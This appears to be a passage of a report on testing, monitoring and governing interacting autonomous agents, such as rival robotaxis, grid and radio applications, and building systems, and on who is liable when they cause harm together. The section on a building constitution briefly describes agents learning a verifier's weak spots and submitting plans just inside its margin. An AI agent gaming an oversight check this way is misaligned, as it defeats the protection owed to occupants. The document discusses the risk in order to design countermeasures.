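4. **Failed communication.** Delay messages, lose some of them, and cut one agent off completely. Then reconnect all the agents at once.
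5. **Staged admission.** Let a few agents into the live system and add more as the evidence improves.

The third stage matters because a developer could tune its agent to the rival products it can access. The tester should therefore keep some partners secret, such as an old software version, a car that never yields and one that responds late. If an agent does much worse with these than with familiar partners, it has probably learned the behavior of particular products.

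### How many encounters are enough

Suppose two products fail in a fraction p of their encounters. The probability of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one encounter fails, it takes about 47,000.

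Testing all 45 pairs of ten products takes 1.35 million encounters, or 30,000 per pair. Testing each product with a copy of itself adds 300,000. An update to one product can void the results of the 270,000 encounters that tested it with the other nine. Testing all 120 groups of three would take 3.6 million encounters, at 30,000 per group.

Even these totals are too low, because the 95% applies to each pair separately. If all 45 pairs had a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about two would pass by luck. Reducing the chance that any pair passes by luck to 5% takes about 68,000 encounters per pair, or 3.1 million in all.

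Sampling encounters between agents in proportion to how often they happen in operation takes less effort, but it can miss a dangerous pair of agents. Suppose one pair accounts for 1 in 1,000 encounters and fails in 1% of them. A random sample of 30,000 encounters would include about 30 between that pair, with a 74% chance that none would fail.

An operator can save work after an update by repeating only the tests that the change could affect. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call for methods that identify which evidence still applies, but these remain a research goal. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked five practitioners at a carmaker to rate 12 open questions about testing on a five-point scale. How to reuse safety evidence after updates averaged 3.8. How much testing is enough for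 driving with several agents averaged 2.8, tied for the lowest score. Five people at one company can't represent an industry, but an operator shouldn't assume that makers are already working on the second question.

### Searching for deadlocks

Random encounters are an inefficient way to discover how agents fail, so testers also search for difficult cases. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, built a tool that searches for deadlocks between self-driving cars:

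1. It simulates several cars with chosen routes and start times.
2. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has stood still for five seconds and B's predicted path conflicts with the one A was about to take. A closed loop of arrows counts as a deadlock.
3. If there is no deadlock, it scores how often the cars' paths cross, and how slowly and how close together in time the cars reach a crossing.
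4. It changes the start times or routes to create more competition for the same space, keeps the new version if the score improves, and repeats the process.

For example, if two cars reach a crossing after 12 and 18 seconds, the tool starts the first car 3 seconds later and the second 3 seconds earlier.

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems in a simulator called CARLA. Roach learned to drive by trial and error, while OpenCDA is a modular system whose cars exchange messages. The roads were a four-way junction, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, with up to about six self-driving cars. The table gives the average number of deadlocks over five runs, with DoppelTest, an earlier tool, for comparison:

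| Driving system | STCLocker: flagged | STCLocker: confirmed by a person | DoppelTest: flagged | DoppelTest: confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 65.4 | 46.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| OpenCDA | 122.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| Total | 188.2 | 94.6 | 58.8 | 34.2 |

STCLocker found far more deadlocks than DoppelTest, but people confirmed only half of those it flagged. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the flagged cases that the driving system Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, yet the two systems had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks.

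The same driving system controlled every self-driving car in a run, so these deadlocks were between copies of one system, not between rival makes. The cars also had perfect information about their surroundings. *Drivora* (2026) describes a three-car deadlock, also between copies of one system. STCLocker needs only the cars' movements, so a tester could use it on a mixed population without access to anyone's software.

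This kind of search cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in the 3/n calculation, because it looks for failures on purpose. Its running time does give a rough idea of how long testing would take. STCLocker took about 71 seconds per scenario, and at that rate 1.35 million encounters would take one such machine about three years, or a hundred machines about 11 days.

### Profiling radio applications

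Mobile operators can reduce the number of joint tests by first comparing how applications behave separately. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, propose a method that *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses:

1. Run each application in a *sandbox*, a test network separate from the real one, under several conditions, such as light and heavy traffic.
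2. Record how often it chooses each value of a setting, and how often each outcome occurs. This record is the application's *profile*.
3. For each pair, calculate how far apart the profiles are, from 0 to 1. Combine the distances for the outcomes that matter to the operator into a severity score.
4. Take the applications in order of priority. Admit each one only if its score with every application already admitted is within the operator's tolerance.

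Each condition needs its own profile, because an application that maximises data rates and one that saves energy may behave alike in light traffic and conflict only in heavy traffic.

The researchers tested this on an emulated base station with six users. Five simple applications each chose radio capacity at random around a different average. The second to fifth applications scored 0.21, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.59 with the first. A tolerance of 0.25 would let only the second run alongside the first, while a tolerance of 0.5 would exclude only the fifth. For users who needed high data rates, the fifth application reduced throughput by 32%, but even the second, which the stricter tolerance would allow, reduced it by 16%.

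One reported score looks wrong. The score between the fourth and fifth applications is 0, which should mean their profiles are identical, but their scores with the first application differ widely.

A more basic weakness is that the method measures how differently two applications behave when they run separately, so two copies of one application would score 0 even if they blocked each other or corrected the same error twice. Scores for pairs also don't show how larger groups behave. The five random applications did not react to the network, so this test could not reveal a feedback loop. An operator can instead profile several applications running together as if they were one, but then it still has to run the joint tests.

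### What simulation can hide

A simulator that is easier on the agent than reality creates *false confidence* by missing real failures, while a harsher one raises *false alarms*, so engineers spend time on faults that the real agent does not have. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Most try to narrow it, but only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This matters because a more realistic camera image does not show that the simulated car brakes when the real one would.

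The gap also undermines the sample-size calculation, which assumes independent encounters. Suppose a simulator lets two cars detect each other at 80 metres, but in heavy rain real cars detect each other only at 40. All 30,000 simulated encounters then contain the same error, and running more of them doesn't correct it. A second simulator helps only if it does not share the assumption. Replaying recorded traffic is also limited, because recorded vehicles cannot react to what the new agent does.

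The best check on a simulator is to repeat some of its encounters with real equipment and count both those that pass only in simulation and those that pass only in the real test. Suppose 190 encounters pass in simulation and 4 of them fail on a test track. That is a false-pass rate of about 2%, so the simulator cannot support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, however many it runs.

### Admission in stages

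Grid engineers already test equipment from several vendors in stages before connecting it to long-distance direct-current lines. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* describes how the European project Best Paths first tested vendors' computer models in more than 1,000 scenarios, then tested their physical control cabinets. A later project, InterOPERA, requires test platforms that can run the vendors' actual control code, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. TU Delft's *Enabling Interoperability of Multi-Vendor HVDC Grids* describes a step-by-step procedure that any new vendor can use to test its hardware.

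In *Development of guidelines and HIL simulation on the control and protection scheme*, Kasuga, Yamada and colleagues (2026) in Japan found that each device operated properly within common guidelines, but some results appeared only when equipment from different vendors ran together. They describe countermeasures for these results. *Testing models and physical CP replicas prior to interaction studies* (2026) reports that laboratories could combine vendors' models, but limits on the simulation's time step were holding back real-time tests with replicas from several vendors.

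An agent can start on the live system in *shadow mode*, in which it receives real data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. This reveals strange proposals but not how other agents would respond to them. The next step is to activate a few agents in one area, and to stop expanding if failures reach a number set in advance.

Small trials miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 trips, ten cars that each make 20 trips a day will encounter it about every 500 days, but a thousand cars will encounter it about every five days. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* that companies can no longer ignore such events once they have about a hundred cars. Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways. When two rival fleets in the same area both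 double in size, their trips double but the encounters between them roughly quadruple.

### What to measure in operation

Serious accidents are too rare to give early warning of a trend. Four other measures can change sooner:

| Measure | Example | What an increase may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Two cars cross the same point less than a second apart | Shrinking safety margins |
| Waiting cycles | Car A waits for car B, and B waits for A | Deadlocks, including those that clear before anyone reports them |
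| Repeated reversals | A power setting goes up, down and up again | Agents undoing each other's changes, or a loop gain close to 1 |
| Correlated actions | Forty chargers start in the same second | A shared clock, threshold, price or software fault |

A rise in near misses from 20 to 40 a week is unlikely to be chance, whereas a first collision after a year without one could easily be. The operator should divide the number of near misses by the number of encounters, because traffic may also have grown.

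Detecting *waiting cycles* requires a record of which agent is blocking which. Timing how long cars stand still is less accurate. When Cheng and colleagues replaced this record with a timer, the share of flagged deadlocks that people could confirm fell from 68% to 46% for Roach and from 40% to 20% for OpenCDA. Even with the record, many alarms are false, so a person should check a suspected deadlock before the operator acts on it.

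The size of each change is a better indicator of repeated reversals than the overall spread. Suppose one setting goes 20, 30, 20, 30 and another goes 20, 23, 27, 30. Their standard deviations are similar, at 5 and 3.8, but the root mean square of successive differences is 10 for the first and 3.4 for the second. Brach del Prever and colleagues use this among other measures, and in their tests it grew as the conflict between two applications became more severe.

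Monitors need to compare *correlated actions* with what chance would produce. If 100 chargers each start six times an hour at random moments, one starts about every six seconds, so 40 starts in one second must have a common cause.

All four measures are more useful when the operator breaks them down by product pair and software version, so owners need to report which version each agent runs. An average over all traffic would hide the dangerous pair in the earlier example, which accounts for only 1 in 1,000 encounters.

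### Intervening across several vehicles

Some monitors can also take control. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, describe a system that puts a computer beside the road. Each participating car sends it a position, a speed, a planned path and a processed view of the surroundings. The computer adds data from its own sensors, predicts the next three seconds and checks for four hazards:

- *Collision:* a car's predicted position, with a safety margin, overlaps that of another road user at the same moment.
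- *Stop signal:* a car is about to pass a red light or stop sign without stopping.
- *Deadlock:* cars have stood still without a valid reason, and each is waiting for the next in a closed loop.
- *Stalling:* a car has stood still without a valid reason and is not waiting for anyone.

Cars that pass all four checks continue with their own plans. For each of the others, the computer generates several possible paths, including one that just brakes, and looks for the best combination without conflicts. It also records which car should yield, so that two cars do not swap roles a moment later. A switch in each unsafe car then makes the car follow its assigned path.

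Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes, each with two to eight self-driving cars running the same system. These are the totals for all seven:

| Violation | Without CoSafe | With CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 371 | 30 |
| Missed stop signals | 12 | 0 |
| Deadlocks | 56 | 18 |
| Stalled cars | 53 | 12 |

Violations fell by 88% overall. In a separate test, three different driving systems shared each route, which is closer to a street with rival robotaxis. Violations in that test fell by 78%, from 79 to 17.

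The results also show why the cars need a joint decision. ARGUS, an earlier system, takes over each unsafe car separately. On the three driving systems used to compare it with CoSafe, ARGUS greatly reduced collisions but increased deadlocks from 14 to 40, while CoSafe reduced deadlocks to 8. When the researchers changed CoSafe to let each unsafe car choose its own best path, one driving system had 82 collisions, compared with 21 without any intervention.

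CoSafe does not change the driving software, but it needs extensive access. Every participating company must share its cars' plans, supply the processed view in a common format and let an outside computer override its cars. The road authority needs sensors and a detailed map at each site. If owners refuse to participate, CoSafe treats their cars as obstacles whose movements it can predict but not control. In the experiments, all the driving systems used the same software to produce the processed view, which rival companies would first have to agree on.

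About one in six of CoSafe's interventions was unnecessary by the researchers' measure, and delayed or lost instructions made it less effective. For one driving system, CoSafe reduced violations from 34 to 3, but only to 12 when its instructions arrived half a second late and to 8 when 30% of them were lost. A car that receives no instruction follows its own plan, so if the roadside computer fails, traffic keeps moving but without CoSafe's protection.

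### Withdrawing an agent

If monitoring shows that an agent is dangerous, switching it off at once may cause a new failure. Unless a collision is imminent, the operator and the owner can withdraw it in five steps:

1. Stop giving it new trips, reservations or tasks.
2. Let it finish its current task or move to a safe place, and confirm that its reserved space is empty before releasing it.
3. Replace any service it provides. If a battery is supplying 50 megawatts, another source should increase its output as the battery reduces its own.
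4. Return its settings to known defaults. In the AURA experiment, the energy agent left the radio cell's cap at 44 of 51 blocks. If the operator had only switched that agent off, nothing would have raised the cap again.
5. Withdraw large fleets in batches, and check the four measures between batches.

The operator can often withdraw an agent from the conditions it handles badly and keep it running elsewhere. Waymo suspended its freeway rides after the construction-zone incidents but kept its cars driving on other streets, then gradually restored the freeway rides after updating its software.

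An agent also needs a *fallback*, something safe that it can do by itself when it loses contact or its software fails. Stopping is the obvious choice, but it can replace one failure with another. When CoSafe finds no safe combination of paths, it brakes all the unsafe cars. With a driving system called VAD, collisions fell from 133 to 6, but deadlocks rose from 1 to 5. That is a good exchange if somebody then clears the road. A suitable fallback depends on the sector:

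| Sector | Fallback | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Pull over, away from junctions and emergency routes | Stopping in a traffic lane |
| Power grids | Stay connected and follow fixed rules based on local frequency and voltage | Disconnecting at the same threshold as everyone else |
| Factories | Finish the released part of the route and wait in a bay | Stopping in a narrow aisle |
| Radio networks | Return to fixed capacity quotas | Keeping the last settings indefinitely |
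| Drones | Complete the reserved route, or land at a site chosen in advance | Hovering, or turning back through unreserved airspace |

A fallback must also work when every agent uses it at the same time, since a network failure or a faulty update can affect a whole fleet. If a street has room for 30 cars at the kerb and 50 try to pull over, 20 will block traffic. The operator should simulate all the agents using the fallback at once, and limit the fleet to the number of cars that can fit at the kerb.

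## Deciding who is responsible

Thorough testing and monitoring will not prevent every harm, and some harms have no single agent to blame. Suppose a robotaxi from company A and one from company B meet at 6:00 p.m. on a street with room for only one car between the parked vehicles. Each stops to let the other go first. A minute later, another car from company A pulls up behind the first. At 6:02 an ambulance stops behind company B's car, so neither of the first two cars can reverse. The ambulance crew phones both companies, whose remote staff clear the street at 6:08. The ambulance has lost six minutes, although no car hit anything and each did what its maker intended.

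Four parties could have done something about it:

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, which runs the fleet | One of its cars had stopped in the street | Sending in another car behind it |
| Maker of the driving software | What its car does when the other car also waits, if it had tested this | A car that waits indefinitely when it has room to reverse |
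| System operator, here the road authority | The width of the street and any earlier complaints | The standoff, with a passing bay or a priority sign |
| Regulator | How often rival fleets block each other, if they have to report it | Two licensed fleets with no common rule for narrow streets |

One company may be both owner and maker, as Waymo is for its driving software. The distinction matters more when a delivery company buys its vans from another company, because the buyer can change the vans' routes but not how they yield.

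### Controls at three levels

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by how much governance the agents' owners share. One organisation may control every agent, several may accept common rules, or nobody may have authority over all the agents. Where several organisations accept common rules, the report places controls within each organisation, in the agreement between them, and in the infrastructure their agents share.

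Reid and colleagues cover only agents that run on language models and do not claim their findings apply to other kinds. The three levels still fit robotaxis because they depend on who has authority over what, not on how the software works.

*Within its own organisation*, company A could stop sending cars into a street where one of its cars is already stuck. The stuck car would then have had free space behind it, and if remote staff had answered the ambulance crew within 30 seconds, the street might have been clear by about 6:03. Company A needs nobody's permission to make these changes, but it would pay for the extra staff and detours while company B shared the benefit.

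The companies could make an *agreement* that the westbound car always reverses. Both cars had free space behind them at 6:00, so they could have cleared the street before the ambulance arrived. Reid and colleagues also recommend joint tests, shared incident reports and a procedure for disputes. They want agreements to define their terms, because two organisations can use the same word differently. One robotaxi company might report every standstill as a stoppage, while another reports only those that last two minutes.

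The *shared infrastructure* could include a single channel from the ambulance service to every fleet. If the service had sent out the ambulance's route at 5:58, neither company's cars would have entered the street, and the crew would not have needed to work out whom to phone. However, a false or outdated message could clear the wrong streets, and if the channel failed, it would affect every fleet at once.

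When agents compete for a resource, voluntary restraint can fail for the same reason as with the two depots. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared infrastructure to enforce quotas or prices, and to slow or pause agents automatically when their total use gets too high. They would keep the trigger secret so that agents cannot exploit it.

Secrecy works poorly for a power grid, though it may suit an online marketplace. A data centre's owner needs to know when the grid operator might cut its supply so that it can protect its equipment, and an unexpected cut to many sites could also disturb the grid. Reid and colleagues also point out that an operator that halts agents across several platforms may have no clear legal protection for doing so.

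### Reconstructing what happened

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators can fail to attribute a harm. The record may be incomplete. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to find. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

No single step was decisive in delaying the ambulance. Perfect records would show that each car waited for the other, which is already clear from the street. Removing either car would have prevented the standoff, so by that test both companies are equally responsible. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance. If the companies had agreed that westbound cars reverse, the owner of the westbound car would be answerable for its failure to reverse.

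Records still help show whether each party did its part. Reid and colleagues propose that every organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature commits the organisation to the record but does not prove that the record is true. The organisations' clocks also have to agree. If company A logs its car's arrival at 6:00:02 and company B logs its own car's arrival at 6:00:01, company B's car appears to have come first. But if company B's clock was three seconds slow, its car came second.

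An investigator also needs to know whose agent it was. Licence plates make this easy for cars, but it is harder for software that bids for power or adjusts a building's heating. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tools for agents in digital environments. *Identity binding* links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can include details such as which tools it may use or how much it may do without approval. If a utility's agent creates ten helpers to negotiate with ten buildings, their IDs can link them all to the original.

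An ID could also have helped the ambulance crew. A licence plate shows which company to phone, while an ID could show the software version and whether the car was already waiting for remote staff.

Chan and colleagues discuss several objections:

- *Privacy.* Identification can expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action.
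- *Security.* Attackers could use IDs to find valuable agents, or steal an ID and act under it.
- *False assurance.* An ID can carry certificates that the issuer never properly checked. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one.
- *Adoption.* An ID is useful only if the other parties recognise it.

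Even an honest certificate describes one agent. Both cars in the narrow street could have had one.

The remedies Chan and colleagues propose are incident reports and *rollbacks*, which cancel or undo an agent's actions. Agents could report on one another, so company B's car might report that company A's car is stuck before anyone phones. The system would need protection against floods of false reports, which agents can easily produce.

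A market operator could use a rollback to cancel a mistaken power sale before delivery. Nobody can roll back physical harm, so Chan and colleagues suggest preventing it or paying compensation. Easy rollbacks also create a *moral hazard*, because developers and users have less reason to supervise agents if somebody else pays to undo the agents' mistakes. Making users pay part of that cost, like the deductible on an insurance policy, would restore some of their incentive to supervise.

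### A constitution for a building

An arbiter can block a harmful command before anyone needs a remedy, but somebody has to write its rules, decide who may change them and answer for its mistakes. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes that the agents in a building should have a written constitution for this purpose. It would have four features:

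- It binds every agent in the building, whoever made it.
- It governs how the parties make and change ordinary rules, such as tariffs.
- It is harder to change than those ordinary rules.
- A *verifier* that is independent of the agents enforces it. The verifier uses a computer model of the building to check each command before it reaches the equipment.

Ghoroghi illustrates this with a hypothetical office building on a summer afternoon. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit to 27°C in return for payment. The constitution sets a ceiling of 28°C to protect people who are not part of the agreement. At 1:20 p.m. the grid's agent offers to pay for a 120-kilowatt cut in demand from 2 to 4 p.m.

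1. The building operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kilowatts, because a larger cut earns more.
2. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5°C, give or take 1.2 degrees. The worst case is 28.7°C, which is above the ceiling, so it refuses the plan and returns its reasons.
3. The operator's agent revises the plan. It will cool the building beforehand and cut only 120 kilowatts.
4. The verifier now predicts a peak of 26.7°C, or 27.9°C in the worst case. It accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

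The verifier applies the margin of error only to the 28°C ceiling. It uses the central prediction for the 27°C limit because the parties who agreed on that limit can account for the risk in their price.

The result depends heavily on the size of the margin. With a margin of 1.4 degrees instead of 1.2, the revised plan's worst case would be 28.1°C, and the verifier would refuse that plan too. Ghoroghi calls his figure illustrative and notes that margins in real buildings are commonly larger. A building with a less accurate model would need a larger margin and so would have less flexibility to sell.

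He also offers a test for which rules should be hard to change. A rule belongs in the constitution if letting the parties present change it could, at worst, do more harm than the delay and rigidity of protecting it. That harm typically falls on people who are absent or arrive later, such as next year's tenants. Rigidity can also be expensive, as Germany found when it had to retrofit hundreds of thousands of solar installations.

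The verifier's mistakes are a serious problem, partly because some are much easier to detect than others. If it wrongly accepts a plan, thermometers will show that the rooms got too hot, but a wrongly refused plan never runs, so there is nothing to measure. Ghoroghi suggests rerunning refused plans on a more accurate model with the actual weather and occupancy, and letting people decide appeals.

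Agents could also learn where the model is weak and submit plans just inside its margin. Ghoroghi would limit how often they can resubmit a plan, and penalise agents whose measured results are repeatedly near the edge of that margin. Approving requests one at a time may also lead agents to race for the building's spare capacity, since each approved plan uses some of it. The constitution would need a rule for sharing that capacity, which he leaves as an open question.

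Tenants may object that they did not choose the agent that represents them. Somebody also has to set the 28°C ceiling, which Ghoroghi calls a political choice. A ceiling that suits most office workers might be dangerous for someone vulnerable to heat.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a building, and a worked example cannot show that it would handle thousands of requests across a district. Like any arbiter, the verifier would also work better for a landlord's cooling system than on a street shared by rival robotaxis.

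### What current rules cover

Annex III of the *EU AI Act* classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that trades a battery's power for profit would probably not qualify, but an arbiter that keeps a power line within its limits might. Ghoroghi accepts that his own verifier could qualify. EU vehicle-approval law, rather than the Act's high-risk rules, governs most driving software in cars.

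The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and, from 2 August 2028, to AI embedded in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Even then, the Act will mainly regulate each product on its own. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Each provider bears this duty separately, and rival providers do not have to test their systems together. Ghoroghi finds no current instrument that expressly provides assurance for agents that comply individually and then interact.

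In North America, NERC's Level 3 alert of 4 May 2026 comes closer to covering interaction. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), concerns the risks that data centres and other computing loads pose to the high-voltage grid. NERC issued it in response to sudden drops in demand and oscillations of the kind described earlier. A previous alert had only recommended good practice, and the replies to it showed that grid organisations generally lacked adequate procedures.

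The new alert directs seven "Essential Actions" at organisations such as transmission owners and operators, according to EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. It therefore covers the combined effect of many owners' equipment, but works through the organisations that run the grid and does not bind the data centres' owners.

The NERC alert has less legal force than its name suggests. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that recipients "must implement" the actions. However, the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that recipients must answer 33 questions about the actions but face no penalty for failing to carry them out. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes registering large computing loads themselves, which would make them subject to NERC's reliability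 standards.

Road rules mostly deal with one company at a time. Under Texas's 2026 licensing rules, which implement Senate Bill 2807, a company needs authorisation from the state Department of Motor Vehicles to operate driverless vehicles commercially. It must have a plan for how first responders should handle its vehicles, and the department can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Two companies can each meet these requirements without showing that their cars can pass each other. State law also prevents cities from writing their own rules for automated vehicles, although Austin can still put up a priority sign that applies to all traffic.

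At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and require recalls. An investigation it opened in December 2022 into robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, covered cars that became immobilised and might obstruct emergency vehicles. A recall can correct a fault in one maker's product, but it is poorly suited to a standoff in which each car behaves reasonably on its own. The agency's crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025, would not cover the ambulance's delay either, because there was no crash.

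California can close an area to every autonomous fleet at once during an emergency, which is more useful than a separate plan from each company. But this power does not determine which car should reverse when two meet on a narrow street.

### Who pays

Liability rules affect how much companies spend on preventing harm as well as who pays for it afterwards. Suppose two companies run equal fleets that together delay ambulances often enough to cause €1 million of harm a year. Each company could spend €300,000 a year on better software and more remote staff, which would reduce the harm by €400,000. If both did so, they would spend €600,000 and €200,000 of harm would remain, so the total cost to society would fall from €1 million to €800,000.

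| Liability rule | Do the companies act? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with the bill split equally | No | The companies pay €1 million |
| Fault, with the right standard of care | Yes | Victims bear €200,000 |
| Shared fund, with equal levies that cover all claims | No | The companies pay €1 million |
| Shared fund, with a surcharge of more than €100,000 for failing to act | Yes | The companies pay €200,000 through the fund |

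Under *strict liability*, companies pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. This gives a company a strong incentive to prevent harm that it would cause alone. But if two companies split the bill, each would have to spend €300,000 on prevention to save itself only €200,000, because its rival gets the other half of the saving. If each had to pay the full amount, one to the victims and the other as a fine, both would invest in prevention. However, together they would pay twice the value of any remaining harm, which could discourage them from offering useful services.

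Under a *fault* rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a court decides that reasonable care means spending the €300,000. A company that doesn't spend it pays €600,000 if its rival is careful, or €500,000 if its rival is careless too. Spending the money is cheaper in both cases, so both companies spend it. But nobody compensates the victims for the remaining €200,000 of harm, because neither company was at fault.

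The fault rule also requires the court to know which precautions were reasonable. A court can easily check how quickly a company answered the phone, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the maker of a driving policy should have trained it differently. Once a company meets the standard, it has no financial reason to try anything safer.

A *shared fund* can compensate victims without proof of which agent caused the harm, so it suits cases like the ambulance's delay. Ghoroghi lists such a fund as a possible way to pay for harm in buildings, financed by levies on agents in proportion to their use. Such a levy weakens the incentive to take care, because each company shares the saving from its own precautions with the others. With two equal fleets, each company gets half of that saving, and with ten it would get only €40,000 of the €400,000.

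A surcharge can correct this. With two fleets, acting already saves each company €200,000 in levies, so a surcharge above €100,000 makes the €300,000 worth spending. The fund could impose the surcharge on companies with too few remote staff, or charge companies for each blockage. Charging for blockages rewards any precaution that works, but it also gives companies a reason to hide blockages, so the fund would also need reports from the road authority and emergency crews.

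Makers in the EU face a form of strict liability too. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must still show that the product was defective, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This covers some interactions between products, but courts might not regard two rival robotaxis on the same street as products that people use together.

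The rules can also be combined. A fund could pay the ambulance patient promptly, then recover the money from any party that neglected a duty assigned to it in advance. The owner might have to answer emergency calls, the maker to ensure that its cars can reverse out of a standoff, and the road authority to act on repeated complaints about a street. If no party had neglected its duty, the fund would bear the cost. Payment still comes too late to help somebody whose treatment was delayed. Ghoroghi makes the same point about office workers in an overheated room, and concludes that compensation should supplement protection in advance, not replace it.
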